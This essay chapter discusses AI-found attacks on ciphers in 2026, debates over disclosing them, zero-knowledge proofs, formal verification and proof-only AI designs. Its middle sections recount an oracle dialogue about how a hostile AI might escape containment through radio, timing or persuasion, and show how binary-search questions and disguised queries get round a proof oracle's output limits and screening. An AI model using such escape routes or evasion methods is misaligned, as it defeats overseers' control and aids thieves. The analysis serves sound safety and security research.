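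This last point is weaker for school exercises than it was in 2023, when GPT Base got half of them wrong. Current models rarely make mistakes at that level, and few people regret that calculators made them slower at long division. The point is stronger for research mathematics, where someone still has to judge whether a formal statement means what it should, like the person who found the three wrong statements in a Lean library. Learning to do this takes years of training, which starts with school exercises. In the Chinese study, high-achieving students lost more than others, and many future mathematicians presumably come from that group.

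The loss may not be permanent. In the same study, the effect of five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in mid-2025, even though the models improved, so students or teachers may be adapting. The harm to students who copy their homework is fairly well established. The fear of a lasting decline is reasonable, but no study has followed students long enough to show whether fewer of them will be able to check advanced mathematics.

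### Misuse or side effect

Cheating in a competition is a mild form of misuse, because the cheater deceives the organisers and may take another student's place in the next round. Copying homework also breaks a rule, but most of the harm falls on the student who copies, and the student doesn't intend it. In the Turkish experiment, students used a tool that the researchers had given them, in class with a teacher present, and still learned less. Most of the lost learning is therefore a side effect of ordinary use.

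Developers commonly guard against misuse by having models refuse harmful requests. But a request for a line through (−2, 3) isn't harmful, and a developer can't tell from the wording whether it comes from a student avoiding homework or an engineer who needs the result. A school is in a better position, because it knows who its students are and can watch them work.

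## Disclosing or withholding dangerous results

A developer has little control over who uses its model's answers, but it can decide which of its own discoveries to publish. The decision is easy for most mathematics, but publishing an attack on a cipher in everyday use both warns people to replace the cipher and teaches thieves how to break it. Security researchers face the same conflict over software bugs. They usually handle it with coordinated disclosure, telling the people who can fix a flaw before they tell anyone else, but this system works poorly for attacks on ciphers.

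### Why a cipher takes years to replace

When a researcher reports a bug in Firefox, Mozilla can repair it and send the repair to every user. Nobody can do this for RSA, because thousands of companies have built it into their own products and each would have to replace it. A replacement also has to reach both ends of a connection, because a browser can't use a new cipher with a bank's server that supports only the old one.

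Large services can do much of this work for their customers. Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The rest of the work will be slower. Some equipment keeps the same protection for its whole working life, according to *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026). Only the owner of a Bitcoin holding can move the coins to a safer type of address.

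An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish replacing their old public-key systems. According to Matishak and Martin, the most important systems must have new encryption keys by 2030 and new digital signatures by 2031. It makes sense for encryption to come first, because spies can record messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose replacing a cipher takes $y$ years, messages must stay secret for $x$ years after someone sends them, and an attacker will have a practical method in $z$ years. Some of the messages are then exposed if

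$$x + y > z.$$

For example, a hospital that takes four years to replace its cipher and must keep records private for twenty needs the old cipher to hold for 24 years. If a practical attack arrives in year ten, a spy can read any encrypted records copied during the first four years, even though the hospital stopped using the cipher six years earlier. Forging an old-style signature, by contrast, is useful only while somebody still accepts such signatures.

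Withholding an attack is meant to increase $z$, and a public warning is meant to reduce $y$. But a warning can also reduce $z$, because attackers can learn from it where to look.

### The publication dispute of the 1970s

The US government has tried before to stop people from publishing cryptographic research. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was almost alone in the field until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that papers at its conferences might break the arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers took the warning seriously. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two of his students' work himself, because the university was less sure it could defend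 them than him. At MIT, the inventors of RSA waited months before mailing their paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it.

The next year the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep secret a cipher device he was trying to patent. It withdrew the order within weeks, after protests. Justice Department lawyers advised that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required mathematicians to get permission before publishing their ideas. In 1981, researchers could begin voluntarily sending papers to the NSA for review, but this scheme gradually fell out of use.

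Publication turned out well in this case, since RSA went on to protect online commerce. But most of the disputed papers were about building ciphers, which defenders could use, so the precedent is weaker for papers about attacks.

A closer precedent is the discovery by IBM researchers in 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher they were designing, which became the US standard, and after talking to the NSA they kept the method secret. Outside researchers published it around 1990. Secrecy protected the US standard for about 15 years, but in the meantime other designers unknowingly built ciphers that the method could break.

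Other secrets didn't last as long. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the same system as RSA in 1973, and the MIT group found it independently four years later. All of these discoveries came at the pace of people working without AI.

### The HAWK and lattice disclosures

HAWK was an easy case for coordinated disclosure because nobody was relying on it and it had designers whom Anthropic could tell about the attack. The designers helped review the attack before Anthropic announced it in July 2026. They then withdrew HAWK from NIST's competition (Birch, 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*).

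The November lattice papers concerned standards that millions of people already use. On November 16 Anthropic sent the results to several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), and it also told the US government. The papers came out on November 30, and CIRG published its assessment the same day. The two weeks gave outsiders time to work out, partly with the help of AI models, how much computation the attack would need against real systems. As a result, anyone who heard that Claude had attacked the replacements for RSA could immediately read that the attack was far from practical.

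The group could also give practical advice. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer would need far fewer operations to break the old systems than the new ones. It encouraged people to combine schemes based on different mathematics, choose the highest security level an application can support, and design systems that can replace a scheme quickly. It also wants NIST to approve more alternatives, even less efficient ones.

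The secret lasted just under two weeks. Rumours had spread in late November, and Aaronson received a good deal of abuse for telling his blog readers that he had heard them. He later wrote that he didn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once people were talking about it, given that it posed no immediate threat to anyone. The review was worth waiting for, but he has a point about the last few days, when the rumours were already public and the finished paper would probably have alarmed people less than the rumours did.

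### The warnings of December 2026

Aaronson had also heard rumours that AI companies were holding back something worse. He wrote on November 30 that he couldn't entirely dismiss the rumours, but that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption.

Two days later the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement, published by the NSA, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". In a separate release that day, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA referred to "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and told the owners of national security systems to speed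 up their move to post-quantum cryptography. That evening eight companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

None of these statements named an algorithm, and many people assumed that the agencies meant the lattice papers. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that they did not. According to Martin, Whitehouse described a separate, new and valid discovery about other algorithms in use. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that they had found weaknesses. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises a December 7 New York Times report that the weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much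 web browsing, messaging and online banking.

In an elliptic-curve system, the owner of a key chooses a secret number $k$, and a computer produces the public key by adding together $k$ copies of a fixed point on a curve, using a special rule for adding points. Working backwards from the public key to $k$ is supposed to be very hard. For the common 256-bit curves, the best published attack that runs on an ordinary computer takes about $2^{128}$ steps.

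### What the headlines got wrong

Some headlines wrongly announced that Anthropic had cracked the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. CIRG's cost estimate shows that it hadn't, and *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC agreed the lattice papers don't threaten that encryption. Others took the agencies' warning to mean that AI had broken major encryption systems. The agencies wrote only that the discoveries affect the security of some cryptography, which could mean anything from a small loss of safety margin to a working attack.

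Some of the reassurance was also too strong, or soon out of date. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. That was true of the public evidence on December 3, but the important evidence wasn't public.

The word "broken" made the confusion worse. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) relays the security writer Bruce Schneier's claim that a source had told him P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a system broken if any attack beats its claimed security. An attack on P-256 that took $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{128}$ would count, but a computer doing a billion steps a second would still need about $4 \times 10^{13}$ years to finish it.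 If an attack took only $2^{60}$ steps, a thousand such computers would finish it in about two weeks.

Nobody has published the real figure. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and thought it would remain "the domain of national security". This suggests that an attack is expensive but perhaps possible for a government. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the issue a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and sounded more worried. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Do not ignore this." These views are compatible if the attack isn't practical yet but replacing elliptic curves needs to start now.

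### How a warning gives away a secret

Outsiders could begin to infer the secret from the advice itself. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods but suggested that 3,072-bit RSA might serve as a stopgap. Days before the New York Times report, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods were on each list and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than people had thought. He also reasoned that the attack needed no quantum computer, because a new quantum method would be a serious threat only if someone had also made big progress in building such a computer.

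Advice has to be specific to be useful, but specific advice shows attackers where to search. Even knowing that a weakness exists helps them. Mythos hardly tried to attack AES at first because it assumed the cipher had no easy weaknesses. A rival who knew that elliptic curves had such a weakness would be much more persistent.

How long the secret lasts depends on how quickly others rediscover it. If this happens at an average rate of $r$ times a year, the chance that nobody does so within $T$ years is

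$$e^{-rT}.$$

If someone rediscovers the weakness every ten years on average, the secret has about a 67% chance of lasting the four years until the end of 2030. At one rediscovery a year, the chance is about 2%. The only evidence so far is ambiguous but points to the faster rate. Anthropic reportedly knew about the weakness by October, and OpenAI had it in November. The two companies describe their discoveries as separate, while the newspaper's sources describe OpenAI's work as a replication. If OpenAI knew what to look for, its speed is weaker evidence of how quickly a stranger would find the weakness.

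Someone might steal a withheld attack rather than rediscover it. Sabin and Olson (2026) note in *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* that an unpublished algorithm of this kind immediately becomes a prime target for foreign spies. The algorithm may be only a few pages long, and a stolen copy can't be recalled.

### The dispute over secrecy

OpenAI's October release of 376 papers in mathematics and physics had already made people suspicious. *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*, in The Information, reported that some of the world's leading cryptographers were worried about where such progress might lead. Birch took up a question from Aaronson's blog about why the list contained no cryptography. The omission may have had an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI not having tried. Birch's explanation was that anyone who could break an important cipher would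 have good reason to keep quiet. In 1917, for example, British codebreakers read a secret German telegram to Mexico, and the government disguised how it had got the text so that Germany wouldn't change its codes.

Birch also wrote, on October 22, that nothing in widespread use had been broken and that elliptic-curve cryptography was still secure. This was a fair summary of the published evidence. But if the New York Times is right, Anthropic had found the weakness by the end of that month, so the published evidence was already misleading or soon would be.

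Another option is not to look for attacks, since an attack that nobody has found can't leak. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen reportedly feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". But this restraint helps only if others show it too, and it deprives defenders of the evidence that failed attacks provide. It would also be hard to apply consistently, since OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis looked like pure theory but led to attacks on lattices.

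Publishing an attack makes it easier to check. Checking such work can be slow, as the attack on seven-round AES showed, and a mistake in a secret attack may survive because so few people can look for it. If the elliptic-curve result contained such a mistake, the world could spend a great deal on a rushed migration for nothing. That is unlikely now, because two companies have found weaknesses and Whitehouse has called the discovery valid, but everyone else has to trust their statements.

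Outsiders also can't tell how far the problem extends. int08h asks about other curves and about several kinds of signature and identity schemes built on elliptic curves. The people who run those systems know them best, but they can't test them against a method they haven't seen.

Soghoian's main complaint is about who knows the details. He understands that the cryptographers with access have sworn secrecy and could lose that access by speaking out. On December 3 NIST, which sets civilian standards, told organisations to speed up and promised a faster schedule for retiring old systems, but it named no algorithms. The NSA has the details, and it has a professional interest in reading other people's messages. Nobody outside the agency can tell whether its mathematicians had already found the weakness. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it discovers.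 Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy, and he doubts that it even covers attacks on the mathematics of a cipher.

These are good reasons to publish more than the agencies did, though not necessarily the method itself. If a government could run the attack, publishing the method would give the attack to every government at once, years before most systems have changed. But officials could name the affected systems, give a rough cost for the attack and set a date for releasing the details. If they had named the systems on December 2, they would have revealed little that a careful reader of the NSA's guidance couldn't work out, and administrators would have known what to replace first.

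### Proving that a result exists

Outsiders must take a secret result largely on trust, but cryptography offers some ways to reduce how much trust they need. The simplest is a hash commitment, which relies on nobody knowing a practical way to reverse a good hash function. Someone can publish a paper's hash, or fingerprint, today and the paper itself next year. Readers can then compute the fingerprint themselves and confirm that the paper existed when the fingerprint was published.

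Before the announcement, Charles Hoskinson, one of the many cryptographers briefed on the lattice result, posted the hash of the paper's title. Roughly ten hours later Michael DeBono posted the title, which he had found by having the AI models Gemini and Fable guess plausible ones. He could check each guess by hashing it and comparing the result with Hoskinson's, so he didn't have to reverse the hash function. If there were a billion plausible titles, a computer checking a million a second would get through them in about 17 minutes.

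Hoskinson could easily have avoided this mistake by adding a random 128-bit number to the end of the title before hashing it, then revealing both later. Anyone guessing would have needed the right number as well as the right title, which is as hard as guessing an AES-128 key. But even a perfect commitment shows only that somebody had a certain text at a certain time, and that text could be nonsense.

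A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it convinces people that a claim is true without revealing why. A small example uses the powers of 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The first eleven are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then they repeat. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that she knows which power gives 13, without telling him that it is the seventh. (Bob could find it in the list, but with numbers hundreds of digits long he couldn't.) One round works as follows:

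1. Alice picks a random number, say 9, and sends Bob the ninth power, which is 6.
2. Bob tosses a coin to choose one of two questions.
3. On heads, Alice reveals the 9, and Bob checks that the ninth power is 6.
4. On tails, she adds her secret to her random number, 7 + 9 = 16, and subtracts 11 because the powers repeat. She sends 5. Bob checks that the fifth power, 9, equals 6 × 13 = 78 with multiples of 23 removed, which is also 9.

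If Alice could answer both questions in the same round, she could subtract one answer from the other and get the secret. Someone who doesn't know the secret can therefore prepare for only one of the two questions and gets caught half the time. The chance of bluffing through 20 rounds is about one in a million. Bob learns nothing useful because he sees only one answer per round, and each answer on its own is a random number between 0 and 10.

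In 1987 the US government briefly put a secrecy order on a patent application for a way to prove one's identity with zero-knowledge proofs, although the Israeli inventors had already described the method in public.

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a dangerous result. Its researchers had designed a more efficient quantum circuit, the equivalent of a program for a quantum computer, for attacking 256-bit elliptic curves. They published the circuit's approximate size but kept its design secret. No existing quantum computer could run the full attack, so they could not demonstrate it. The proof let outsiders confirm that the researchers had a circuit within that size that gave correct results on a set of test inputs.

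In principle the same technique works for any claim that a computer can check, including "I have a file that Lean accepts as a proof of this theorem". A company could use it to show that some attack on P-256 takes at most a certain number of steps. The theorem would have to be public, and experts would have to check that it meant what the company claimed. Many attacks, including the one on HAWK, also rely on unproved estimates, so there may be no complete formal proof to hide.

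If an attack runs in a reasonable time, the company can demonstrate it with a simpler test. An outside group could generate a hundred new key pairs and send the company only the public keys. If the company returned the matching secret keys, the group would know the attack worked without learning how. The company would have to require proof that the group already knew the secret keys, because otherwise someone could include a bank's public key in the test and get the bank's secret key back.

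## Systems restricted to proofs, and proofs of security

A zero-knowledge proof can convince outsiders that a result is correct while telling them almost nothing else. A developer could restrict an AI system in a similar way, so that it takes a mathematical statement and reports only whether it has found a valid proof. This is the strictest form of the output version of the claim, that nobody can put a system to harmful use if it may release only checked mathematical statements. It also removes the worry that a proof millions of lines long could hide a message, because nobody outside the system sees the proof.

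### The provability oracle

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an article from the former online encyclopedia Arbital, develops this design through a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do damage. When she puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, he suggests that it could manipulate the radio waves or the people listening. When she cuts its answers down to a few bits, he points out that their timing could carry information. In her final design, people choose a theorem beforehand and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of modern mathematics. A proof checker reads the attempt and outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the checker.

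Bob agrees that this might work. Even if the AI is brilliant and hostile, it doesn't choose the question, and a sound checker won't accept a false theorem. It can at most withhold a proof it could have written.

Bob objects that the system is now useless. When Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he asks how that would save the world. Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the safety of advanced AI. Its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they want rather than proving them. Bob thinks such an oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but his own only a week or a month ahead. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems. Bob rejects this because it would give a hostile AI many more ways to influence how people design the next one.

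A system restricted to proofs could be useful without saving the world. Number theorists have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, so they would be pleased to have it confirmed, even if they learned nothing about why it is true. An engineer who wants to know whether a program can crash can already state the theorem and only needs to know whether it is true.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is much more optimistic about a similar oracle. In principle, the oracle could solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. According to the post, a user could also extract complete answers, such as designs, by binary search, asking a series of questions that each halve the remaining possibilities.

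Alice and Bob worry about a hostile AI and assume that the people asking the questions are honest. If the person asking is a thief, they can use binary search to extract a secret from a system that only answers yes or no.

### Factoring with yes-or-no questions

Suppose the thief has the public number 8,051 and wants its factors. The smallest factor of a number that isn't prime (leaving out 1) is never larger than the number's square root, which here is just under 90. So the thief is looking for a number between 2 and 89. Each question is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and $k$, with $k$ chosen to cut the remaining range roughly in half:

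| Question | $k$ | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | No | 46–89 |
| 2 | 67 | No | 68–89 |
| 3 | 78 | No | 79–89 |
| 4 | 84 | Yes | 79–84 |
| 5 | 81 | No | 82–84 |
| 6 | 83 | Yes | 82–83 |
| 7 | 82 | No | 83 |

Only 83 remains, and dividing 8,051 by it gives 97. Seven questions are always enough, because the range starts with 88 numbers and seven halvings can narrow up to $2^7 = 128$ numbers to one.

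The oracle reports only whether it found a proof, so a "no" might mean only that it failed to prove a true statement. To check, the thief can submit the opposite statement, for example that 8,051 has no factor between 2 and 45. This also has a short proof for a system that knows the factors. Since 83 × 97 = 8,051 and both numbers are prime, the only other divisors of 8,051 are 1 and itself.

A 2,048-bit RSA number is the product of two primes of about 1,024 bits each, so the same method takes about 1,024 questions. At one question a minute, the thief would have the factors in about 17 hours. The checker would have worked perfectly, approving only true statements. No one is publicly known to be able to factor numbers this large, so an oracle built today would presumably fail to answer. But then the difficulty of factoring would protect the key, and the restriction on the output would add no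 protection.

The same trick works for anything with a short, checkable answer, including software attacks. An attacker with a formal description of a program could ask whether some input whose first bit is 0 makes the program overwrite memory it shouldn't. If the oracle finds no proof, the attacker tries 1 instead. Once the oracle finds a proof, the attacker keeps that bit and moves on to the next. Extracting a 1,000-byte input this way would take at most 16,000 questions.

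A developer could limit the number of questions per account. Ten answers narrow down the possible factors about a thousandfold, which is too little to help a thief when there are roughly $2^{1024}$ of them, and a mathematician with one conjecture needs only one answer. However, thieves can open many accounts. They may also need fewer answers than it seems, because in 1996 Don Coppersmith showed how to compute a factor quickly from half of its bits. A limit would also hinder engineers who need to ask thousands of questions to verify software.

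Screening the questions is also difficult, because the thief can disguise them. If the developer refuses questions about known public keys, the thief can ask about 24,153, which is 3 × 8,051. The developer could catch that by testing whether any known key divides the number. But the thief could also use a standard method to translate the question into a logic puzzle about thousands of true-or-false variables, which would look much like the puzzles engineers submit when they check a circuit.

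The oracle would still be useless for a lot of misuse. It can't write a scam email or explain a laboratory procedure, and asking it whether a molecule is poisonous would require a formal model of the human body, which nobody has. So the output version holds up fairly well for harms that are hard to express in mathematics, but it fails for code-breaking and for attacks on any program that somebody has described formally.

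### Narrow provers and general models

Another way to make a mathematical system safer is to limit what it knows and can do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. It would train only on mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world and would never learn to communicate with people about other subjects. They argue that these limits restrict its potential for seeking power.

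Such an agent would avoid much of the problem with transfer. If a model has never been trained on text about pathogens, better reasoning can't make it more useful to someone who wants to build one. But this restriction does little to protect ciphers, because RSA and elliptic curves are part of the mathematics and computer science literature the agent would be trained on.

Specialised provers did very well in 2025. *When AI Learned to Prove* (Kumar, 2026) notes that Harmonic's Aristotle formally proved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. General models were less independent at first. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, a general programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

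By 2026 general models were producing the leading results. Claude, a general model, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic also used a general-purpose research model for the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The model worked largely on its own for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. De Moura describes a similar result in software. A general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a compression library, in Lean, then proved that decompressing a compressed file always recovers the original, for files up to a gigabyte.

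Proofs of this length are large programming projects, which may be partly why general models do so well. A developer who wants a prover without general knowledge would therefore probably have to accept one that is weaker at mathematics. Restricting a general model to yes-or-no answers preserves more of its mathematical ability, but users can still break codes with those answers.

### Limits on who may ask

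A student and a thief can ask the same question about 8,051 and get the same answer, so a developer might do better to check who is asking. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes limiting some of a model's abilities to users with verified credentials. A classifier would sort the model's output into risk categories, and the system would release a restricted category only to users with the right verification.

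Wybitul suggests starting with two levels. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would need confirmation that the user belongs to a suitable institution. If an output clearly fell into a restricted category, the system would stop and explain which credential the user lacked. In borderline cases it would continue and keep more detailed records for later review.

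One aim is to stop decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful request into many harmless-looking questions. Binary search is an extreme example, since the answer to each question about 8,051 reveals at most one bit. But Wybitul's high-risk list contains no mathematics, so the thief's questions would probably count as standard content.

The right mathematics would be hard to add to the list. Wybitul's more ambitious idea is to train a small module inside the model only on examples from a restricted field. Whenever the model needed that module, a gate would open and trigger the credential check. The proposal is still theoretical for large models. It might suit virology, which has many specialised facts, but much of the number theory used to attack a cipher is ordinary material that students learn, so there may be no separate body of knowledge to put behind a gate.

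Wybitul acknowledges that the scheme would raise privacy concerns, make access unequal and annoy legitimate users whenever the classifier made a mistake. Unequal access would be especially unfortunate in mathematics, where people without an institution can still do good work. Credential checks would also let through a government codebreaker, who would have excellent credentials, and they can't restrict the use of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic applied a simple version of the same idea when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who got a head start of about half a year.

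### Proofs that software is secure

Proofs can also protect software from attack. An engineer states a security property of a program as a theorem, such as "no input makes this program crash", and a model tries to prove it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that language models suit this work because their mistakes don't matter much. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. This is the most convincing case for the claim that checkable answers limit the harm from a model's errors.

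On October 22, 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs, made with the company Theorem, for 123 open-source libraries. The researchers turned each existing fuzz test, which tries random inputs, into a theorem about every possible input up to a certain size. There are $2^{128}$ possible 16-byte inputs, so no fuzzer could try them all.

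According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project covered 239 fuzz tests and took a few weeks. Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The kernel of Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean, checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines and reports that Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library that parses XML.

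The theorems cover only the tested entry points, and a library may have others. They assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. They also apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, while most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. This last gap may close soon. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux.

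More importantly, not crashing is a modest goal. A program can accept forged certificates for years without crashing. A stronger theorem has to describe what the program should do, and someone has to get that description right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that getting the description right is now the bottleneck, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce.

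A proof of security still rests on assumptions that people have to trust. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of the unmodified machine code of the messaging service Signal's standard software, such as authentication and forward secrecy (stealing today's keys doesn't expose earlier messages). The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on some 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that nobody has proved correct. Experts therefore need to review only about one line for every 250 in the proofs, but a mistake could still be hard to spot in 26,000 lines.

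One test suggests that such proofs are reliable for what they cover. A programmer, writing on kirancodes.me, took the verified Lean version of zlib, removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up early on code that supposedly had no bugs, and had Claude attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers at once overnight. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on jmason.ie, reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code. Claude found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

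Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that cryptographic code follows its published standard. Such a proof rules out arithmetic errors in the code, for example, but it can't make the standard secure if the underlying mathematics is flawed. Mythos's attack on HAWK would have worked just as well if HAWK's official software had come with a perfect proof of this kind.

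Attackers can use these methods too. A failed attempt at a proof often reveals a bug, which is how Claude found so many of them. Anthropic published the theorems that Claude couldn't prove. These could help volunteers finish the work, but they might also help attackers decide where to look. But a completed proof favours the defender more clearly than a patch does, because it rules out a whole class of attacks on that program instead of fixing one bug.

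### Guarantees about harm

Some researchers want to extend this approach from programs to the effects of AI on the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call proof "humanity’s most powerful tool for controlling AGIs", meaning AI systems with human-level general intelligence. Their reasoning is that no system can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it becomes. (The flaws found in Lean's kernel in 2026 are a reminder that a real checker can still accept one.)

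Dalrymple and colleagues turn this into a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it fails to.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers $n$ steps. The real system then stays within the specification with probability at least

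$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees safety with only about 37% probability. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the probability is 99.9%. A model of a processor might be that accurate, but a model of how people respond to advice almost certainly couldn't be.

The verifier has improved by far the most since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote then that strong guarantees for even fairly simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialised work. Two years later, Claude proved such properties for 239 programs in a few weeks. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports the wider plan. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written at ARIA, made the case for combining scientific world models with proofs, and the agency's *Funded projects* lists teams working on the mathematics,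 on verification and on how such systems would fit into society. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has a more limited plan to verify Signal in stages. The most visible successes so far all concern software, where the world model is a description of a computer.

Defining harm is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on a great many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. An easily measured substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may work until a capable system or a determined user looks for ways around it.

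They answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. AI could also help by drafting specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree. In the meantime, they recommend narrow tasks whose specifications people can write, such as a machine that provably can't make the DNA of certain pathogens. This check targets harm directly and would work regardless of who used the machine or why, but it protects only against the pathogens its specification covers.

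For broader harms, Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide together which risks are acceptable, and that decision is still some way off. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the regulation of AI, beginning with "Define the harms and acceptable risks". Even an agreed definition would be difficult to apply to code-breaking. Factoring 8,051 harms nobody if it is a homework problem, or if the owner of the key has asked for a test. A specification that allowed both uses but stopped a thief would need a world model that includes who owns each key and what they have agreed to.
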